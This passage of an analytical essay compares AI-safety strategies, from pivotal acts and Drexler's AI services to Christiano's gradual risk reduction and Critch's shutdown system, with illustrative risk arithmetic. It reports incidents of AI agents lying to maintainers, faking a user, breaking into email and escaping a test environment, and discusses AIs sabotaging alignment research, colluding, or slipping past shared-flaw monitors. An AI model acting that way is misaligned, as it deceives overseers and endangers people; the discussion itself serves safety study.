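The ratio could be below one for some software attacks, since a single repair protects every computer that installs it. For a pathogen it could be very large, because an attacker needs only one successful release, while the defenders have to protect billions of people. Drexler doesn't estimate the ratio for any kind of attack. The design contests are, in effect, meant to find it. If a contest showed a ratio of a million for some weapon, the defenders' thousandfold advantage would not be enough, and they would have to prevent others from getting the necessary materials.

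The argument from resources supports looking for a defense, but it doesn't show that one exists for every weapon. It also implies that if one organization ran security services that outmatched the rest of civilization combined, it would have superpowers by Bostrom's definition. Drexler accepts that the first project to automate AI research might open a wide lead over the second and gain a decisive advantage. A large advantage over rogue agents is safe for everyone else only if several parties share it, or if other people can restrain whoever holds it.

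### Keeping people in charge of strategy

Drexler thinks competition will push people to hand over tactical decisions to AI, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where slow decisions are bad ones. Strategy changes more slowly. American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it still provides for a swift and overwhelming response. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader with very little time could choose one by instinct. Leaders could also approve a strategy in advance that gives the machines a lot of flexibility in an emergency. He expects senior officials to keep their authority, because each further decision they gave away would bring more risk and less benefit. But he allows that more powerful people might stop trusting these officials and force them out.

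Under Drexler's proposal, people could keep making the strategic choices, but someone who chooses from a list of options depends on whoever wrote the list. Drexler would have developers judge an advisory system by how well its plan would work if someone adopted it, and give the system no credit for getting the plan adopted. The system would then have no incentive to manipulate the reader. He admits that competition may favor appealing advice anyway.

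Tactical decisions can also add up to a result that nobody chose. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within the hour, and regulators concluded that high-speed trading programs had contributed. Each trade was a tactical decision. A security system that disables a suspicious laboratory within seconds also makes a tactical decision. If the laboratory is in another country, that country's government may treat the action as an act of war before any official has reviewed the options.

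Drexler compares his proposal with a more familiar one, in which a single, extremely powerful AI takes control of the world and optimizes the future according to human values. He thinks it is impossible to define those values in a way people would generally accept, or to build a system they would trust with the job. He also repeats his warning that powerful rivals would try to stop any bid for world control.

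These are strong objections to an AI ruler, but most of them don't apply to a pivotal act that only gains time. The only one that clearly does is the danger of provoking others, and a worldwide security system also carries that danger, especially while it is being built.

### The services model as a forecast

Drexler (2019) described his model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico. It is therefore fair to compare the model with what happened.

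The main criticism is that AI moved toward large general models. Many readers of the 2019 report came away imagining that companies would train a separate system for each task. Language models made this look wasteful. Suppose, to use an illustration from a later critique of the model, that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs the same either way. For a thousand tasks, the totals are:

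separate systems: 1,000 × $1 trillion = $1,000 trillion

one general model: $999 billion + 1,000 × $1 billion ≈ $2 trillion

Under the second arrangement, the first useful service would arrive only when the general model was ready, and nearly all the others could follow soon after. Defenders would have less time between the first superintelligent service and the first general agent, since both would come from the same model. A few very large companies would also control the models that almost everything else depended on.

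Drexler conceded some of this in his 2023 reassessment. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, and had not foreseen that one technology would translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought that language models had made general agents easier to develop than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though services had reduced their value. In his defense, the 2019 report never required a service's knowledge to be limited to its task. The translation service he described already had knowledge of chemistry. Developers can also adapt a general model to a narrow job, which may make it cheaper to run.

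The common origin of these services matters more for security than their general knowledge does. If ten independent monitors each miss an attack 10 percent of the time, all ten miss it once in ten billion attacks. If all ten come from one base model, and that model has a 1 percent chance of having a flaw that makes every copy miss the attack, the chance that all ten miss it is at least one in a hundred, which is a hundred million times higher. Using monitors from different companies helps, but less than it might seem, because companies train their models on much of the same text, including text that other models wrote. Having few base models also makes the industry easier to regulate, which a critic of Drexler's 2019 model counted as partial compensation.

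By late 2026, Drexler's predictions have a mixed record. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, and this happened piece by piece, roughly as he expected. No single system is far more capable than the rest. But the same general models provide the services and run the agents, and a user can turn one into the other by changing the instructions and adding some software. Nobody has built the security services Drexler sketched, while agents are already in wide use. These agents cannot yet take over the world, so strong defenses could still come first, but the way companies develop AI will not by itself ensure that they do.

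McCluskey saw this weakness in 2019. As he put it in *Drexler on AI Risk*, much depends on whether relatively responsible organizations develop comprehensive services well before anyone else can develop equally powerful AI. He thought this plausible but considered it one of the weakest parts of the analysis, partly because of another section of Drexler's own report. That section estimates how a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations per second compares with a human brain. Google's translation system of 2016 would use about one ten-thousandth of such a computer to translate a sentence every second. If a person uses about 1 percent of the brain's activity for equivalent work, then

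0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 100

and the computer has about a hundred times the brain's capacity. Drexler's estimates for various tasks range from 10 to 1,000. They are rough, because nobody knows what fraction of a brain does the equivalent of machine translation, and they concern running a system, which takes far less computing than training one. But a single high-end AI chip now performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the estimates are even roughly right, small groups could run very capable systems once someone had trained them.

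McCluskey also suggested that if developers had to give their systems broad, open-ended goals to compete, this would be a warning sign that the risk was high and that something was wrong with the services model. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that comprehensive services and normal vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

### If the dangerous systems come first

Drexler proposed a fallback in case the first powerful systems turned out to be unified, opaque and untrustworthy. Developers would return to an earlier, harmless version and train again, making many systems compete to produce the smallest program that could still learn a wide range of tasks, from robot control to spacecraft design. Facts about geography or history take up space without helping a program learn, so the competition would remove them, leaving the program without the knowledge it would need to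 plan against people. Engineers would then train the small program separately for each job.

The idea is ingenious, but today's leading models became general in nearly the opposite way, by training on enormous amounts of text about the world. The fallback would also take time, because a developer that had just discovered its best model was untrustworthy would have to set it aside and start again while rivals a few months behind continued.

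Another response is to ban the agents. Keep The Future Human argues for closing "the Gates" to uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while allowing many other kinds of AI, which it calls tools. Services would then come first by law, without relying on the market to produce that order. But governments would have to enforce the ban on every capable developer before the superintelligent security services exist, using ordinary inspectors and today's AI. If they can do this, they will already have done much of what Yudkowsky thought only a pivotal act could do.

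### What would leave the preparation unopposed

A heading in Drexler's sketch is "Unopposed preparation enables strong defensive capabilities", but he does not explain who might have opposed it. The easier reading is that no superintelligent enemy exists yet. On that reading, whether preparation is unopposed depends on whether the forecast about timing is correct. But human rivals can also interfere with preparations, and Drexler does not discuss how they would react.

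Drexler argues that civilizations as a whole will pursue the goals that Bostrom attributes to powerful agents, such as security and resources, and could devote "literally astronomical" resources to them. This is hard to reconcile with another part of his report. To counter the fear that a pool of AI services would unite into one scheming agent, he argues that groups of rational agents don't behave like one rational agent. There is no standard way to combine their preferences, and game theory shows that agents who each act rationally can all end up worse off. The same reasoning applies to governments, so the rival states in a civilization may all want security and still fail to prepare for it together.

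Some steps would meet more opposition than others. A company or a government can run design contests in its own data centers without anyone's permission, though rivals would worry if they learned what the red team was doing. Some early defenses, such as better software, would harm almost nobody's interests. Surveillance would meet more opposition. States have the greatest physical capabilities, so a system that put an upper limit on what every untrusted actor could do would have to look inside states' military laboratories, which no great power allows a rival to do today.

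Defenders could get past this point by agreement. Every government able to obstruct the system would have to believe, while the system was still incomplete, that joining was safer than staying out. This path requires no single decisive act, but an agreement that let inspectors into every country's most secret laboratories could also let them into its AI companies, and could end much of the acute risk before the superintelligent defenses were ready.

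Without an agreement, the defenders would need a lead so large that other countries' objections made no difference. Using that lead to install surveillance and physical controls in unwilling states would be a pivotal act in the ordinary sense, even if AI services carried it out. Drexler's warning about provoking powerful actors would then apply to his own proposal.

Time is another problem on either path. Until the defenses are finished, nobody can be allowed to release a rogue agent that the partial defenses couldn't stop. If preparing takes five years and followers are three months behind the leader, either dangerous capabilities have to arrive late or someone has to hold the followers back. Partial defenses would reduce the risk in the meantime, so the useful ones should be installed as soon as they are ready, but the preparation would still face opposition.

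Drexler acknowledges that he leaves the transition open. He asks how the perceived interests of powerful, risk-averse actors might align well enough to produce an outcome most people would approve of. He also leaves open how the services would physically enforce their policies and how many different systems of law could coexist. The question about interests has to be answered first, because a poor answer would prevent anyone from finishing the system.

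### Restricted access or guards everywhere

In a LessWrong response to McCluskey's review, a reader who had watched a talk by Drexler argued that his proposal leads back to the concentration of power it was supposed to avoid. The reader reasoned that someone with full access to comprehensive services could attempt anything, including destroying the world. So either most people must have only limited access, which makes those with full access rulers nobody can remove, or protective systems have to be everywhere. The reader gave the example of a terrorist group that sends a self-replicating probe to Jupiter disguised as a science project. Systems that widespread would, in the reader's view, have to make decisions on their own and would amount to AGI.

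The example exaggerates the cost of the second option, because inspecting rockets before launch is much cheaper than guarding Jupiter. The choice is also less stark than the reader made it, since a service can translate for anyone and still refuse to design a pathogen. A cash machine refuses withdrawals without having any ambitions, so a service that disobeys its user need not have an agent behind it.

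Open-weight models make the objection stronger, because their users can retrain them to stop refusing. Protection then has to come from controls on materials, equipment and large amounts of computing. Those controls would have to cover every bottleneck that a serious attack must pass through, though they would not have to reach everywhere. If the design contests found an attack without such a bottleneck, the reader's second option would be roughly right.

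The same reader also raised a problem about timing. If the United States secretly developed much better AI hardware, other countries would lack the machines to run its software even if it leaked, and the balance between equally advanced powers would be gone. A country might also be able to stop another's bid for control only by briefly taking control itself, for example by sending its own nanomachines around the world to destroy the attacker's. Drexler's sketch relies on defenses that are already in place, which would be preferable. But if one side got ahead while those defenses were being prepared, briefly taking control might be the only option left, and it would closely resemble a pivotal act.

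### Drexler's work on security since 2022

In his later work, Drexler still prefers many AI systems to one. In an essay on what he calls open agencies, he argues that people should guide AI systems that plan and carry out work, rather than hand consequential tasks to a single opaque agent. He presents this arrangement as fault-tolerant, meaning that it can keep working when some of its parts fail.

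The bigger change is in how Drexler treats rival powers. He now works on the geopolitical implications of advanced AI at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, according to *About the Author*. In *AI Prospects*, a newsletter with essays from June 2024 onward, he writes extensively about relations between states. In a May 2025 essay, he argues against betting the future on victory in an AI arms race, because uncertainty about AI and its military uses is so great that cooperative stability offers better security.

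In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) now proposes that surveillance use "structured transparency", which means controlling exactly what information flows to whom and for what purpose. For example, a state might let an AI inspector examine a missile plant and report only whether the number of missiles exceeded a treaty limit. The other side could then verify compliance without learning the plant's designs. Within a country, similar rules could restrict what the authorities learn about citizens, under permissions that can later be revoked. Drexler hopes that limiting disclosure in this way will ease the security dilemma and remove the need to concentrate power that someone could abuse. The technical obstacles include reliability and computational difficulty, and both sides would have to trust the inspecting system.

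This answers the problem of opposition better than anything in the 2019 sketch, because a government can accept an inspector that reveals one number more easily than it can accept general surveillance. But it is also easier to escape, because a state that can revoke its permission can do so when it decides to cheat. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The expulsion gave other governments almost four years of warning, which they failed to use, and with AI they might have only months.

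In another essay from May 2025, on what he calls "coercive cooperation", Drexler proposes using strategic pressure to overcome barriers to arrangements that benefit both sides. So he no longer assumes that the preparation will be unopposed. Such agreements bind governments, but the threats in the acute risk period also include small groups that have downloaded a model and are not party to them. Each government would still have to find and stop such groups on its own territory, using something like the surveillance and physical measures in the 2019 report, and show the other governments that it had done so.

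## Many aligned systems lowering the risk step by step

Paul Christiano thinks the danger could shrink gradually as many ordinary AI systems do useful work, and that no single piece of that work would have to be decisive. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants to end the danger with one act, and Drexler with a finished security system.

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He has led alignment work at OpenAI and AI safety at a US government institute, and he recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agrees that AI could seize power in an abrupt coup, that dangerous systems may arrive before experts agree they are dangerous, and that a policy of not building powerful AI needs a kind of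 cooperation that has often failed. He therefore objects to the pivotal act without assuming that governments will cooperate or that misaligned AI would be safe.

### Christiano's case against the pivotal act

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's story leaves out the years before the dangerous AI appears. Developers keep training AI systems to do impressive things, and this training selects against systems that hide what they can do. So before any AI can design molecular machines, earlier systems will have done things almost as impressive. Those systems will already have either killed people by more ordinary means or greatly advanced human research. In either case, the world will be different from that of 2022 when the first AI able to build such machines appears.

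He also objects to the power that a pivotal act requires. A laboratory strong enough to restrict computers everywhere could dictate anything else it liked, and existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Preferring a pivotal act to ordinary policy work requires extreme confidence about how governments behave, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky has justified that confidence. A treaty could be unlikely to succeed and still be the better option. Yudkowsky considers an aligned AGI almost out of reach, and the act cannot succeed without one. If that gave the act a 1 percent chance, a treaty with a 5 percent chance would be five times as likely to succeed.

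### How ordinary systems would reduce the danger

Christiano names three ways for aligned systems to shorten the period of risk. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. He describes each only briefly, so the mechanisms need more explanation.

Alignment research makes each new model less likely to turn against its operators. Christiano expects AI systems to produce ideas, find problems in them and suggest fixes well before they can double the pace of AI research. People would not have to trust these systems first if they could check the work. Christiano thinks they could, because in nearly every field verifying a result is much easier than producing one. Developers could also select AIs for skill at raising compelling objections to other AIs' proposals.

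How well people can check an AI's work depends on the kind of work. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, but if an AI proposes a training method and predicts that it will keep a far more capable model honest, developers can't test that prediction until they have built the model. Faster alignment research also helps less if capability research speeds up with it. If AI doubles the pace of both, developers will reach each new level of ability having done no more alignment work than they would have done otherwise, and governments will have half as long to respond.

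Demonstrations can lower the risk by changing what people do. A developer who has seen an AI deceive its operators may slow down, and a government may make others slow down, so fewer dangerous systems get built. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano used a real case in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When human maintainers got in the way, it lied to them, created a false user to vouch for the code, and broke into a maintainer's email.

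That incident is more persuasive because nobody staged it as a warning. But Christiano wrote in 2022 that there is a good chance people would respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the danger. A week after the first lecture, he called for AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he admitted few people share this view. The vivid demonstrations have not yet produced the restraint he wants.

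"Free energy" is a metaphor for resources that a newly escaped AI could easily get, such as badly secured computers and well-paid work that no machine yet does. Suppose a rogue system can do a $1,000 job with $10 of computing. Without other AIs, it makes $990 a job and needs about 10,000 jobs to earn $10 million. If ordinary AI services have already pushed the price down to $12, it makes $2 a job and needs five million jobs. The competition has slowed the rogue system's growth by a factor of about 500 without making it any less capable.

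This is Drexler's distinction between a supercapability and a superpower applied to money. Unlike his four steps, this process needs no design contests or inspectors, because it happens whenever businesses buy AI services. For the same reason, nobody is responsible for checking that it goes far enough. The argument also leaves out theft. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that illegal niches, which law-abiding systems can't fill, may matter. The post adds that the AIs that come to dominate the economy might collude.

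### Whether safety work can keep pace

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) turned this outlook into something closer to a strategy in *AI for AI safety*, which describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI does more of the research that produces still better AI. In the safety loop, people use AI that is currently safe to improve their defenses and their understanding, which lets them safely use more capable AI to improve the defenses further. Safety work keeps up if the safety loop runs faster than the capability loop, or if people use what they have learned to hold the capability loop back.

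Carlsmith sorts the work by what it improves. Safety progress, in which he includes hardening the outside world against rogue AI, raises the level of ability that a developer can handle safely. Risk evaluation shows developers how close they are to that level. Capability restraint lets them stop before passing it, and AI could help by negotiating agreements or by inspecting a rival's computers without revealing the rival's secrets. He thinks automated alignment research matters most and doubts that using up free energy is the best focus for safety efforts. He quotes Christiano's remark that no particular act needs to be pivotal, and calls the accumulated result a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

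Carlsmith's plan depends on what he calls a sweet spot, a range of ability in which AI systems can radically improve the defenses but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. Yudkowsky says this middle ground does not exist. Carlsmith isn't sure that it does, but he makes a point missing from the 2021 dialogues, that the upper limit of the range can move. An AI that could take over a badly defended world might be unable to take over a well-defended one, so improving the defenses early could let people safely use more capable AI systems to improve them further.

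If developers can manage only a limited pause, Carlsmith sees a case for pausing in this range, when AI labor can make the most of the time. He also gives reasons not to wait. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, because people would have practiced it, and others have reason to doubt a developer who races ahead while promising to stop at the last moment. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises a related difficulty. Such plans need developers to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people, and the reviewer expects a jump to superintelligence soon after that point unless someone interrupts it.

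Carlsmith regards three objections as fundamental. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, which could keep them from getting good work out of an AI capable of it. Power-seeking AIs may sabotage safety research while working honestly on capabilities. Any AI able to help enough may already be able to take over. He adds that AIs may gain the skills for safety work later than those for capability research, that time may run out, and that companies may not invest enough.

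Some optimists worry too little about sabotage, which would be hard to detect in alignment research. An AI that held back on capability research would produce models that score worse, but much alignment research has no comparable score. A slightly unhelpful AI could steer a project toward a dead end, and its human supervisors might conclude only that the problem was hard.

Events in 2026 suggest that the capability loop is ahead of the safety loop. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. At that pace, a sweet spot that would have lasted a year lasts six months. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within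 a year unless developers slowed down. According to the summary of that interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control, and he hopes that the AIs will work out the solution along the way, which would leave the safety loop very little time.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that he draws the two loops for a single developer. Each developer has its own level of ability and its own safe limit, and everyone's survival depends on all of them. One careless company's mistake can kill everyone, even if the other companies have stayed within their own limits for years.

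### Why good AIs might not be able to stop bad ones

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considered a world where some people have powerful, well-behaved AGIs. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argued that in many scenarios these AGIs would not protect everyone from out-of-control AGIs that somebody else builds.

One reason is that attack may be easier than defense. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* estimates, speculatively, that attackers now have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security. The post recommends defenses in several imperfect layers, and then explains how such defenses can fail. Extra layers help only on the routes they cover. If there are five separate routes to a takeover and each has a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

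1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

The post's version of this point, which it calls the "single domain theorem", is that an attacker who wins in any one domain sufficient for a takeover has won altogether. This follows from the definition of "sufficient", so the useful work is finding out which domains qualify. Biology might, but persuasion alone probably wouldn't if a persuader also needed factories and weapons.

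Byrnes's second reason is that people may not trust their good AIs. Even with alignment completely solved, this would remain a problem if nobody could verify that the solution had worked. An aligned AI might correctly advise its owners to let it patch every hospital's computers tonight without waiting for permission, but a misaligned AI might give the same advice. Sensible owners would refuse both. Cautious people will be slowest to grant the powers that would make a good AI useful in an emergency.

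Cautious people also obey laws and are reluctant to use their AIs aggressively, while a rogue AI ignores such limits. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI following its owners' instructions has owners whom a court can punish, so unlike a rogue AI, it can't spread through other people's servers or pay for help with stolen money. Aligned AI therefore changes surprisingly little about preventing dangerous projects. With political support, governments can already shut such a project down, and without that support an aligned AI has no more right to do so than anyone else. The lawful side does have advantages, including money, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

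Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks only extreme measures might work, such as preventing all AGIs by force, relying on friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct, or building an enormous defense after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. He considers all of them unlikely. His argument therefore leads back toward the pivotal act, but offers little hope that anyone will perform one well.

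### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful about defense. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published that April. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, lets them infect almost everyone, and sets them off with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everybody else's defenses stay roughly where they are, even though people in the same scenario cure cancer and even aging by 2029.

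For biology he proposes cleaner indoor air, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He guesses that these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimates that defenses could cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20, and concludes that even measles could no longer spread. Epidemiologists usually put measles at 12 to 18 new infections per case in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 gives 0.7 to 1, and the outbreak dies out. Dividing by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, and the outbreak keeps growing. His conclusion therefore needs the upper part of his range, and a superintelligent designer would try to make something worse than measles that also evades the tests. To catch such a virus, he relies on equipment that looks for unfamiliar viral sequences in the environment.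 His more modest claim is easier to accept. He argues that the defense only has to make it likely that an attack partly fails, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose from a failed attack.

He thinks computer security ends up favoring the defender. Once everyone has good tools for finding flaws, software developers can run them before releasing their code, leaving few flaws for attackers to find. He grants that in the short term an attacker who alone had such a tool would find many flaws, and measured head starts for defenders are only months long. To counter persuasion, he would give people AI advisers that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. An adviser could be somewhat weaker than the persuader because the person's own judgment would help too.

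Buterin says he prefers more "armor the sheep" and less "hunt down all the wolves". Armor is the best available answer to Byrnes because it avoids two of his objections almost entirely. An air filter needs no special legal powers, so its owner doesn't have to trust it with any. It works the same way against a virus from a rogue AI as against one from a colleague. It is harder to turn against people than a worldwide surveillance system. It also doesn't frighten rival governments, which makes it much more defensive than most of what Drexler sketched in 2019.

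Defenses will not cover everything, though. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, observes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because dressing everyone in body armor isn't feasible. His main objection is that the only systems able to build good defenses would be the ones planning the attack, since in his scenario every superintelligence is misaligned and the leading companies have absorbed or crushed their competitors. Another commenter, Abram Demski, added that such AIs could fail to produce any defense that would get in their way, or produce a poor version. Buterin had already set a similar condition himself. His defenses work only if local authorities that are not all controlled by the leading AI run the world's physical security, if that AI cannot hack every defense at once, and if it does not control what people read and hear.

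The researcher Tom Davidson disagreed with Kokotajlo about how far a well-behaved rival could lag behind. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month lag would be fatal. Davidson replied that both a takeover and a large program of physical defenses would take years, so six months should matter little. He also thought human experts could list promising defenses themselves and grow suspicious if the AI kept missing the good ones. Kokotajlo doubted that people would reach agreement based on that evidence, since companies often neglect good ideas without plotting anything.

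Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that how much a lag matters depends on how fast AI improves. If every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, and if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. When ability doubles every year, a three-month lead gives an advantage of about 19 percent. When it doubles every month, the same lead gives an advantage of eight to one. Kokotajlo said he would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during the fastest period of progress, and the gaps between public models are now about that size. He would also need at least one of those companies to have an aligned AI, and he expects alignment work to take more than three months.

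Having many AIs is no protection if they are all misaligned, because they might unite against people and share the gains. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, considered this likely among superintelligences. Davidson answered that one AI could do better by betraying the others to humans in return for a reward. The researcher known as davidad is more optimistic. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he expects rogue AI and large numbers of aligned AIs to arrive together, with the aligned ones proving things to each other mathematically and forming a defensive coalition. He thinks good AIs will resemble one another while each rogue goes wrong in its own way. That may be true of their values, but good AIs with a common origin could still share a flaw, and rogues with different aims could all benefit from removing the people who might switch them off.

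In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built an AI in advance to talk people out of delusions brought on by AI chatbots. Buterin's arguments show that many defenses are possible, but Yudkowsky's example suggests that companies and governments tend to pay for a defense after the harm has started.

### An illustrative model of falling risk

A simple model makes it easier to see what this disagreement is worth. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at a rate of 10 percent a year and that alignment research, demonstrations and better defenses halve it every two years. Adding up the rate over all future time gives

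0.10 × 2 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.289

and the total chance of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−0.289) ≈ 25 percent

A decisive act that was available today and certain to end the danger would lower the total risk only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe was below 25 percent. If the act took two years to prepare and no catastrophe happened in that time, the remaining risk would be 13 percent, so the act would have to be safer than that. After four years, the limit would be 7 percent. An act that might not work would have to be safer still. For example, an act today with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it didn't, a 50 percent chance of ending the danger would leave a total risk of 30 percent, compared with 25 percent without the act.

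Now let the number of capable actors grow. The yearly rate is the number of actors multiplied by the risk from each, and if the number doubles every two years while the risk from each halves, the rate stays at 10 percent. Over ten years the chance of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−0.10 × 10) ≈ 63 percent

and it keeps rising toward certainty.

| Yearly rate, starting at 10 percent | Catastrophe within ten years | Catastrophe ever |
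|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 13% | 13% |
| Halves every two years | 24% | 25% |
| Halves every five years | 42% | 51% |
| Never falls | 63% | Certain in the end |

The case for accepting nearly a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, as Yudkowsky is willing to do, depends heavily on which row is right. An act that risky would double the danger if the rate halves every two years, but would break even after about seven years if the rate never falls. Much of the apparent difference in temperament between Yudkowsky and Christiano could come from different guesses about this trend.

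The kinds of help Christiano lists affect different parts of the rate. Alignment research lowers the risk only from actors who use it. Demonstrations can reduce the number of actors who try. Armor and competition for resources lower the risk from all actors, whether or not they use alignment research, which is a reason to value them more highly than Carlsmith does. Open-weight models and cheaper computing increase the number of actors. Solving alignment would not remove this problem, since some owners might order an obedient AI to attack. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first groups to control AGI will therefore probably attempt a pivotal act before the most dangerous kind of AGI spreads, even if the act is risky.

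Christiano's recent estimates are close to the model's starting point. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that in Toronto he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. An even chance over three years corresponds to a steady rate of about 23 percent a year. If the rate began there and then halved every two years, the total risk over all future years would still be 49 percent.

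In this model, if developers stopped all dangerous work for one year while defensive work continued at its usual pace, the total risk in the original case would fall from 25 percent to about 18 percent. A two-year pause would bring it to 13 percent. Constantin reports that Christiano wants a narrower pause, which would stop improvements to training algorithms while companies fix their security. He thinks the fixes would take months, possibly six to twelve. Much of the risk from existing systems would remain, but his proposal needs agreement among only a few companies, and he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

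The model leaves out several things that could reverse its results. It assumes that risk changes smoothly, while Yudkowsky expects almost no risk until some system is capable enough to win, and then a great deal at once. If he is right, years of falling accident rates would be little evidence that the next system is safe. The model also treats actors as independent and alike, though one leader may be far more dangerous than twenty followers, and one shared flaw could affect them all. It assumes that a decisive act is ready to use and that preparing it changes nothing else, but rivals who learned of the preparations might race harder or attack. Finally, it counts every outcome short of catastrophe as equally good, including survival under a permanent dictator.

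## A shutdown system for rogue AI built by many institutions

Andrew Critch agrees that humanity has to change course sharply to survive AI, but he doesn't want one laboratory, government or machine to make the change alone. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch 2022) is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure. Non-nuclear devices around the world would also emit electromagnetic pulses to burn out the electronics of any hardware that appeared to be running a rogue AI.

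Critch would call it a pivotal act if one institution built this system and imposed it on everyone else, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did part of the work, such as designing the emitters or installing them on their own territory. The same machines could end up in the same places either way, but a process can happen in stages. One country could install emitters at its own data centers, find that they go off by mistake, and remove them before its neighbors copied the idea.

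Critch also thinks a process would alarm rivals less. A company planning a pivotal act would need staff willing to attack other people's property, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether those staff might someday turn on the company. He doesn't predict that a process would succeed, and he admits his example needs many more details before anyone could say it would make the world safe.

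### Whether the first laboratory has to stop the others

Two months earlier, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch 2022), he had criticized an argument that he said he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
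3. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first step, and he would accept the second if "the group allows" were changed to "the world allows". The conclusion doesn't follow, because the danger from other projects shows only that somebody has to stop them. A laboratory approaching AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders can help regulate everyone, including the laboratory.

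He is right about the logic, because the argument, like Yudkowsky's, rests on an unstated premise that nobody else will act in time, even after seeing the evidence. One commenter replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and that people who favor pivotal acts have usually noticed this premise and are simply much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions.

AI companies have since unintentionally supplied the kind of evidence Critch had in mind. 80,000 Hours recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack a separate company, Hugging Face. No government has yet halted AI development in response. The pessimists' premise therefore looks stronger than in 2022, although governments often take more than a few months to react.

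Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely, but he does not think AI developers should be the ones planning to build these tools. A developer that used its AGI to invade other people's property would be relying on a system that might be deceiving it, and even planning to do so would make rivals more afraid and more inclined to race.

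This works well for a leaked AI, which no government would want to protect, but less well for the irresponsible country. If that country had nuclear weapons, an international agency's attack on its data centers could be as dangerous as a company's. Broad support would make the attack more legitimate, but the country's leaders might still retaliate.

### Who would run the emitters

In the comments on the "immune system" essay, Yudkowsky asked Critch what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the world's software so that nobody could break into it even through hardware flaws. He also asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused monitoring, and whether its drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He said he had talked about burning all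 GPUs to be open about how scary such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded milder because it was vague.

The plan doesn't obviously need a dictatorship. National agencies run air traffic control under common rules without a world government commanding them. But a country that runs air traffic control badly mostly endangers people who fly there, while a country that lets a rogue AI grow in its data centers endangers everyone. Yudkowsky's most important question is what to do about a country that refuses to take part, and Critch doesn't answer it in his essay.

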